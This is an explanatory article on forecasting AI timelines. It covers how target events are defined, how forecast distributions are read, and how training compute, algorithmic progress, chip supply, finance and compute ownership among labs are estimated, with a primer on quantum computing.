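# Forecasting AI timelines: the spread of capable model training and the effect of quantum computing

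## What a timelines forecast predicts and what goes into it

An AI timelines forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Forecasters today survey researchers, run prediction markets, or extrapolate measured trends, especially the trend in how much computation developers use to train their systems.

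The central question is what determines the date. Two other questions depend on the same quantities: how soon other developers can train a system as capable as the leader's, and whether new hardware, especially quantum computers, would change the date or that delay.

### Naming the event

AI "timelines" can refer to forecasts of different events. Zvi's November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* lists what people may mean by the word: a system with particular capabilities, AI running AI research without people, a point after which human decisions no longer matter, or even human extinction. One person can give a different year for each without contradiction.

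Transformative AI is the broadest event that timelines forecasts commonly predict. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His longer definition gives several ways AI could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a change. It could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, at roughly human cost. Or an AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the change itself. Only the second of these requires anything close to general human ability. The change required is still very large, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that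 most readers underestimate it. He charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower events, which a company could in principle check from the inside.

| Event | Test | What the test concerns |
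|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution follows from it | The whole world |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding at an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI | All AI research |
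| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nearly all work done at a computer |

Each of the company's tests limits the resources an AI may use. In the 2025 model, an AC may use 5% of the developer's computing power. A SAR may use 1% and must also qualify as an AC. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, a TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though it need not do them all at once.

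By definition, a SAR cannot arrive before an AC. Transformative AI has no fixed place in that order. It might arrive before any SAR if a narrow system transformed one science, or many years after a TED-AI if firms and governments took that long to adapt. To convert a date for one event into a date for another, a forecaster must estimate the gap between them, which is about as uncertain as the date itself. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 60% chance that less than three years would separate an AC from AI far beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

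Much apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use in products and from its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. History is a poor guide to the lag between these stages because past cases vary so widely. American factories waited two to four decades for the productivity gains from electric power, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

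Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047. For "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation, the 50% year was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two definitions seem too similar to explain a 69-year gap. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and took their cue from the question. An older survey also defined "high-level machine intelligence" less strictly, as machines carrying out most professions as well as a typical human, and one passage of the RAND review attaches that older definition to the 2023 results.

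When two people forecast the same event differently, they actually disagree. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Zvi puts the probability of that at somewhat under 50%.

### Reading the distribution

A serious forecast spreads probability over many years and is usually summarized by a few percentiles. The 10th percentile is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10% chance of having happened, and the 50th, or median, is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. In December 2025 Lifland's percentiles for an AC were mid-2027 (10th), mid-2032 (50th) and 2085 (90th). He has since replaced those numbers, but their shape is typical. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, and the 90th is more than fifty years after the median. The long tail reflects the possibility that progress stalls or the model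 is wrong. It pulls the average year well past the median, while the most likely year tends to come before the median, so "the forecast is 2032" is ambiguous. The 10th percentile matters more than the median to anyone who must be ready in time.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and urges people to quote at least two points on the curve instead of the median. He also shows that changing the form of the question doubled the survey's forecast of how long it would take until machines could do every task. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the probability reached 50%, and their median answer was 20 years. The other half gave the probability for a fixed number of years. Their median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

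Conditions are easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI year of 2050 from its expert panel. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. But 2050 is the median *if* most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the typical expert gives that only an 80% chance. The conditional percentiles are 2039 (25th), 2050 (50th) and 2065 (75th). Multiplying through by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Even odds therefore fall somewhere around 2057. (This treats the medians of two questions as one person's opinion, which is rough.)

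The most common condition is that politics doesn't slow development. The November forecasts for SAR, for example, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In an August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they had been unclear about this. Their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them were assuming none. They now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance by some year on that condition, and also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that year. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so quoting the 60% as a prediction about the actual world ignores the chance of a slowdown.

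### How training works, and what it costs in FLOP

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output. Training sets these numbers. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer runs a sequence of tokens through the model to get a probability for each possible next token, then computes an error by comparing these probabilities with the actual next token. In the backward pass, it calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They usually then train the model further on particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the update strengthens the behavior that scored well.

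The unit of cost is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total count for a model. (FLOP *per second* is something else, the speed of a chip.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the rule of thumb that nearly everyone uses. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens,

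C ≈ 6 × N × D.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines on its AI Act, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the guidelines' figure. The rule can also be used to estimate dataset size from compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, and dividing by 6 × 10⁹ gives about 17 trillion tokens.

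Many developers no longer publish N or D, so outsiders estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time and by the speed the chips actually achieved. In another example from the guidelines, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s produce 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, roughly half the rated peak, which is reasonable for a well-run job.

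The rule omits the compute a model uses to compare each token with the others in the passage. Relative to the rest, this is about the length of the passage in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). For a width of 4,096, it adds 2% for passages of 1,024 tokens. It would more than triple the total for passages of 131,072 tokens, though developers do most of their training on shorter ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule against a full count of operations and found only small differences at the lengths they used. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark for research of this kind, keeps the factor of 6 and adds the missing term. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters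 that a token meets. Reinforcement learning fits the rule worst, because much of its compute goes to generating attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, before any update happens.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute alone understates progress, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, whether from better model designs, better training procedures or better data. If the methods of 2026 reach some level with a fifth of the compute that the methods of 2024 needed, the gain A is 5. Effective compute combines the two:

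E = C × A,

in units of the reference year's FLOP. Take the 3.8-billion-parameter model above as the starting point. A developer who later spends ten times as much, with methods five times as efficient, has 10 × 5 = 50 times the effective compute, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the old units. The factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale they add, and forecasters like to count both in powers of ten. A compute-based forecast then comes down to guessing how much effective compute the event requires and finding the year in which E gets there.

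Because of the same A, a later developer can match the old model with a fifth of the original compute, about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Algorithmic progress at a capability level that someone has already reached is called catch-up progress, and its rate can differ from the rate of progress at the frontier.

The formula is less exact than it looks. "A fixed capability" has to mean a fixed score on some measure, and A can differ between a coding test and a measure of text prediction. Lifland and his co-authors concede this in the August update and add that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Multiplying also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, an empirical claim that may be false.

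### Using a model, having its weights, and being able to train one

Diffusion, the spread of AI from its first developer to others, covers three different situations. In the first, people can use a model through a website or programming interface, but the developer keeps the parameters (also called weights) on its own machines and can cut off access. In the second, people have the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model, so they can run and modify the model and the developer can't take it back. In the third, an organisation can train an equally capable model itself, which takes chips, data, skilled staff and knowledge of the method.

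The 6ND rule shows how much the last two differ. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training takes 6, so the compute that trained the 3.8-billion-parameter model would let someone with its weights generate some ten trillion tokens, three times its training data. Using existing weights takes little compute by comparison, but having them isn't enough to know how to build the next model. Lifland and colleagues make the same distinction in their November post when they warn that China could probably steal the "training recipe" for a SAR and maybe the weights too. Anyone who stole the recipe would still need the chips to train a model with it.

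These boundaries are not strict, because using a model can help someone train another. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This matters for the gap between a frontier developer, whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and a follower, which reaches the same capability later.

### What a quantum computer is

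An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ weights, called amplitudes, so 50 qubits need about 10¹⁵ of them. Measuring n qubits destroys the superposition and yields only n ordinary bits, at random, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and read off the right one. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, but for many others they know of no way to gain much over an ordinary computer.

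Qubits are also fragile. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control disturb them, and even good hardware makes an error roughly once in a thousand operations, while useful algorithms may need billions. Error correction spreads the information of one reliable qubit, called the logical qubit, over many noisy physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for errors without measuring the information itself. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. One standard scheme, the surface code, can use over a thousand physical qubits for each logical one. Corrected operations are also far slower than those of an ordinary chip, so a quantum method that needs fewer steps is faster only on problems above a certain size, called the crossover point. To bring an AI date forward, a quantum computer would have to pass the crossover point on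 work that matters for AI, and either supply the equivalent of more training compute, raising C, or reduce the compute needed for a given capability, raising A.

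## Projecting training compute and who owns it

Training compute is the easier of the two factors in effective compute to project, because outsiders can count chips, power capacity and invoices. The usual starting point is a trend in *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI kept that rate in its update of 5 November 2026 and gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. The estimate has changed little from the 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI recommended after analysing models released up to May 2024.

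### What the growth is made of

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it times the FLOP that a dollar buys. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.49. Together, these imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the factor of 5 that Epoch AI measures directly.

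The spending rate is the less certain of the two. The dashboard gives no interval for it, and an older estimate is much lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Spending growth may have sped up, though the two estimates cover different years.

For chips, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66 for the annual growth factor in performance per dollar, based on sales from 2023 to 2025. But performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A projection two years ahead therefore depends partly on guessing when the next generation will ship in volume. The measure also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads don't reach.

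The spending figure already accounts for longer runs, since a run that takes twice as long uses twice the chip-hours, so multiplying by run length would count it twice. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. So the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost is a factor of 1.4 from longer runs multiplied by a factor of 2.5 from more expensive sets of chips.

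Training runs can't keep getting longer, because beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date and uses the chips and methods available when it starts. A run of T years then achieves effective compute proportional to T × e^(−gT), where g is the combined rate of improvement in chips and methods. The best length is T = 1/g. Epoch AI's inputs for this calculation are improvements of 3 times a year in methods and 1.35 times a year in chips, so g is ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the growth that came from longer runs, growth in training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

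Growth in training compute can also be estimated from its physical components. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. The product, 3.6, is somewhat below the 4.2 measured directly because many models are missing at least one of these figures.

### Chips sold and money spent

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100 counts as two. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million of these, and the stock had tripled in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically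 significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These figures allow a rough estimate for today. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million arrived that year. If 2.5 times as many arrive in 2026, that adds 33 million and brings the total sold to about 53 million by the end of the year, 2.7 times the total a year earlier. The largest training runs have been growing much faster. This is partly because runs have become longer and partly because the leading labs have been taking a larger share of the world's chips, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

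Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts Anthropic's growth at 4 times a year and OpenAI's at 3. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026). OpenAI reportedly spent more that year, $16 billion on cloud compute, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

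Growth in spending overstates growth in compute when prices rise, as they did this year. By May the rental price of a chip-hour had risen about 30%. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term rates when demand exceeded its supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

### A projection to 2028

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold each year, it would be 125 times greater by mid-2028, or about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If it grows threefold each year, it would be only 27 times greater.

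To check whether enough chips could exist, the last column below gives the number of H100-equivalents that would have to run for nine months at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. That peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip.

| Growth per year | Factor over three years | Largest run in mid-2028 (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 million |
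| 4 times | 64 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 million |
| 5 times | 125 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 8.9 million |
| 6 times | 216 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 15 million |

If training compute grows 3x a year instead of 5x, the 2028 run is smaller by a factor of 4.6. The slower trend reaches 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2029, only about 17 months after the faster one. If growth slowed only in mid-2026, the delay would be about 11 months. The delay is longer for targets further in the future.

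The chip counts make growth of 5 times a year look demanding. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Hyperion alone could handle the run in the top row. The run at 5 times a year would need more than two Hyperions, or slightly more than one if the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. A single company might own or rent that many chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and would have 27 million at the end of 2027 if it kept quadrupling its fleet each year, but it would have to give a third of them to one run for nine months.

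The starting point already warrants caution, because the trend extended from Grok 4 passes 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025, yet Grok 4 was still the largest known run when Epoch AI summarised its findings in 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If no such run is known by then, either growth has fallen below the trend or developers have stopped disclosing their largest runs, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

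### Power, chip output and finance

Power limits growth mainly because new capacity takes time to build. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so developers have already started most of the sites they could use for a run in 2028. Grid connections can add to the wait. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Even so, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, which is growth of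 3.3 times a year. If runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, the compute used in a single-site run can grow 4.6 times a year. Once run length stops growing, that rate falls to 3.3, and developers must spread a run over several sites to grow faster.

Chip output depends on advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and on high-bandwidth memory, as well as on the factories that make the processors. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Output can still jump when a new generation arrives. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

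Finance is the hardest limit to extrapolate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the "hyperscalers") pay for much of the construction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that their capital spending would be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. This spending has been rising about 70% a year, which, combined with the 1.49-fold annual gain from better chips, gives the observed 2.5-fold growth in new capacity. In June, Epoch AI expected the spending to exceed the five companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing it.

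Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate constraint on compute. It reports that Anthropic's first large build-out attracted nearly $50 billion of debt, much of it arranged before the company's revenue took off. But much of that debt depended on guarantees. Broadcom promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of it, which carried interest rates of up to 5.75%. Lenders wanted 8.5% on a riskier $4.5 billion without the guarantee. OpenAI, by contrast, expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it planned in February, and has reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026).

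The companies' own plans point to slower growth. OpenAI intends to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026). Its spending would reach that total if it started at $50 billion in 2026 and grew about 65% a year. With chips improving 1.49 times a year, OpenAI would be buying about 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, well below its recent pace of growth. Anthropic has commitments of $895 billion, but they run to 2045. Only about $70 billion falls due in the next twelve months, compared with current spending of about $40 billion a year. Both companies could sign more deals, as they have repeatedly done.

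In its May analysis, Epoch AI argued that the present pace of compute growth will end within a few years unless the economy changes. If the top two labs start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% after five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Continuing to quadruple it each year would then require capital spending to more than double annually from a base of around $1 trillion, which seems feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically. An annual growth factor between 3 and 5 is reasonable for a training run in 2028, but 5 is hard to defend for the early 2030s without assuming that transformative AI has partly arrived.

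### Who holds the compute

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed itself, and Meta has roughly a tenth.

The companies that train the leading models often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs, while Google's AI lab DeepMind competes for chips with Google's cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each lab could use in December 2025, counting research, training and serving customers together.

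| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's working chips if buyers take three months to install them and about half if they take six. The labs' share is probably rising, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. The ranking can change quickly because a lab can gain or lose chips by contract. This year, for example, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI.

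All five hyperscalers are American, so American companies own at least 71% of the total, though some of their chips are in other countries. China is far behind in the facilities that outsiders can see. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggling doesn't close the gap. Trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 115,000 H100s, less than 1% of the world's stock. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which ownership figures don't include in China's share.

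### How the estimates go wrong

The first problem is secrecy. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the latest part of the trend of 5-times annual growth rests on few observations. Older estimates are rough too, and Epoch AI labels them "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If compute grows 5 times a year, those factors could put a projection off by up to 8, 17 or 25 months. Random errors largely cancel when an analyst fits a growth rate to many models, but an error in the compute estimate for the training run where the projection starts shifts the whole projection.

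OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Someone tracking only the size of training runs would have seen a decline, even though, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Reinforcement learning also gets fewer operations out of each chip. When converting FLOP into cost, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training, the initial stage of next-token prediction, but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. An outsider who knows the chip-hours and applies the pre-training rate to both stages will overestimate the compute.

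Training compute doesn't include inference, the running of a finished model, even though a model can often do more when it works longer on a problem. FLOP are a poor measure of inference capacity, which also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

The largest errors come from treating a company's whole fleet as one training run. If all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 ran for a year at 30% of peak, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, about 30 times the compute of Grok 4. But OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. Anthropic's accounts show a similar mixture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows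 most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. The filing doesn't show how much of that went to training any one model.

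## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

Analysts can estimate training compute from chip orders and power bills, but they have to infer algorithmic progress, the other factor in effective compute, by comparing models trained at different times. They fit a scaling law with a time term to many models, look for the least compute that reaches a fixed score, or track the price of a fixed score. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from under 2 times to 60 times a year.

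Some authors give a yearly factor and others a halving time. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, the halving time in months is

h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, and in the other direction g = 2^(12/h).

A halving time of 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, or a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8. A factor of 16 a year is four halvings, one every 3 months, and a factor of 60 is nearly six, or about one every 2 months. These differences compound. A level of ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ in two years at the slowest of these rates and 2.8 × 10²¹ at the fastest, a 450-fold difference.

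### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

L is the average error in predicting the next token, E is the part of that error that no model can remove, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. The other letters are constants to fit. Ho's team then replaced N with N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D with D × e^(d(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A later model therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it does. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed error halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

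They fitted this to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published scores on standard collections of text, and tried about 90 variants of the equation. The preferred variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. For the next two years, nearly everyone quoted this as "3 times a year". The figure is now largely outdated because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

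The estimate was also less certain than the interval suggests. Compute and methods improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate in any fit. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is false. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, conceded that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

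### Finding the least compute for a fixed score

The alternative needs no scaling law. An analyst picks a benchmark score and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that did. The analyst then fits a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of these models' training compute against release date. If the line falls by r a year, the compute needed to reach the score falls by a factor of 10^r a year. The analyst repeats this for other scores and combines the slopes.

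The best-known result of this kind is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×. His overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

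The median is more reliable than the figure in the title. Each line runs through only a handful of models, and one score level produced a slope of 30,000 times a year. Without that level, the weighted mean falls to about 25 times a year. The Epoch AI newsletter gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would be 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year. That figure reflects the large amount of compute xAI used for Grok 4 rather than the pace of algorithmic progress.

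A further difficulty is that models soon score close to 100% on a benchmark, after which it no longer tracks progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(s × (c − d)), where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, s a slope for that benchmark and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Models with no benchmark in common can be compared indirectly, through benchmarks they share with other models. Reading reductions in the compute needed for a given capability directly off this scale gave a central estimate of 10 times a year, though individual values ranged from 2 to 400. Their preferred statistical model gave 6 times a year.

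### Tracking the price of a fixed score

Prices reflect the cost of running a finished model, not of training it. For each benchmark, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ × t,

where the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price changes by a factor of e^β₂ each year. They multiplied archived token prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, by the number of tokens each model used. Counting tokens matters because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes very long answers.

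Researchers found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, counting only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. Part of that came from cheaper chips and part from thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms. Rates varied widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

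| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a fixed prediction error | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight prices | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, net of hardware | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), statistical model | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6 | 4.6 months |
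| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct reading | Training compute for a fixed capability | 10 | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, median | Training compute for a fixed index score | 16 | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Training compute for a fixed index score | 60 | 2 months |

Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that one of the two figures near 3 concerns training and the other running, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. He thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs, because small models learn from the largest ones and improve when those improve.

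### Why the figures differ

The largest difference is between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Analysts can measure catch-up progress by comparing the compute used by the first model to reach a capability level with the compute used by later models that reach it. Frontier progress concerns levels that no model had reached before, so measuring it requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the newest model. No developer will spend billions of dollars training a giant model with outdated methods to find out, so analysts extrapolate, as the 2024 paper did. But A in the effective-compute formula has to represent frontier progress when the formula is used to forecast when a new capability will arrive.

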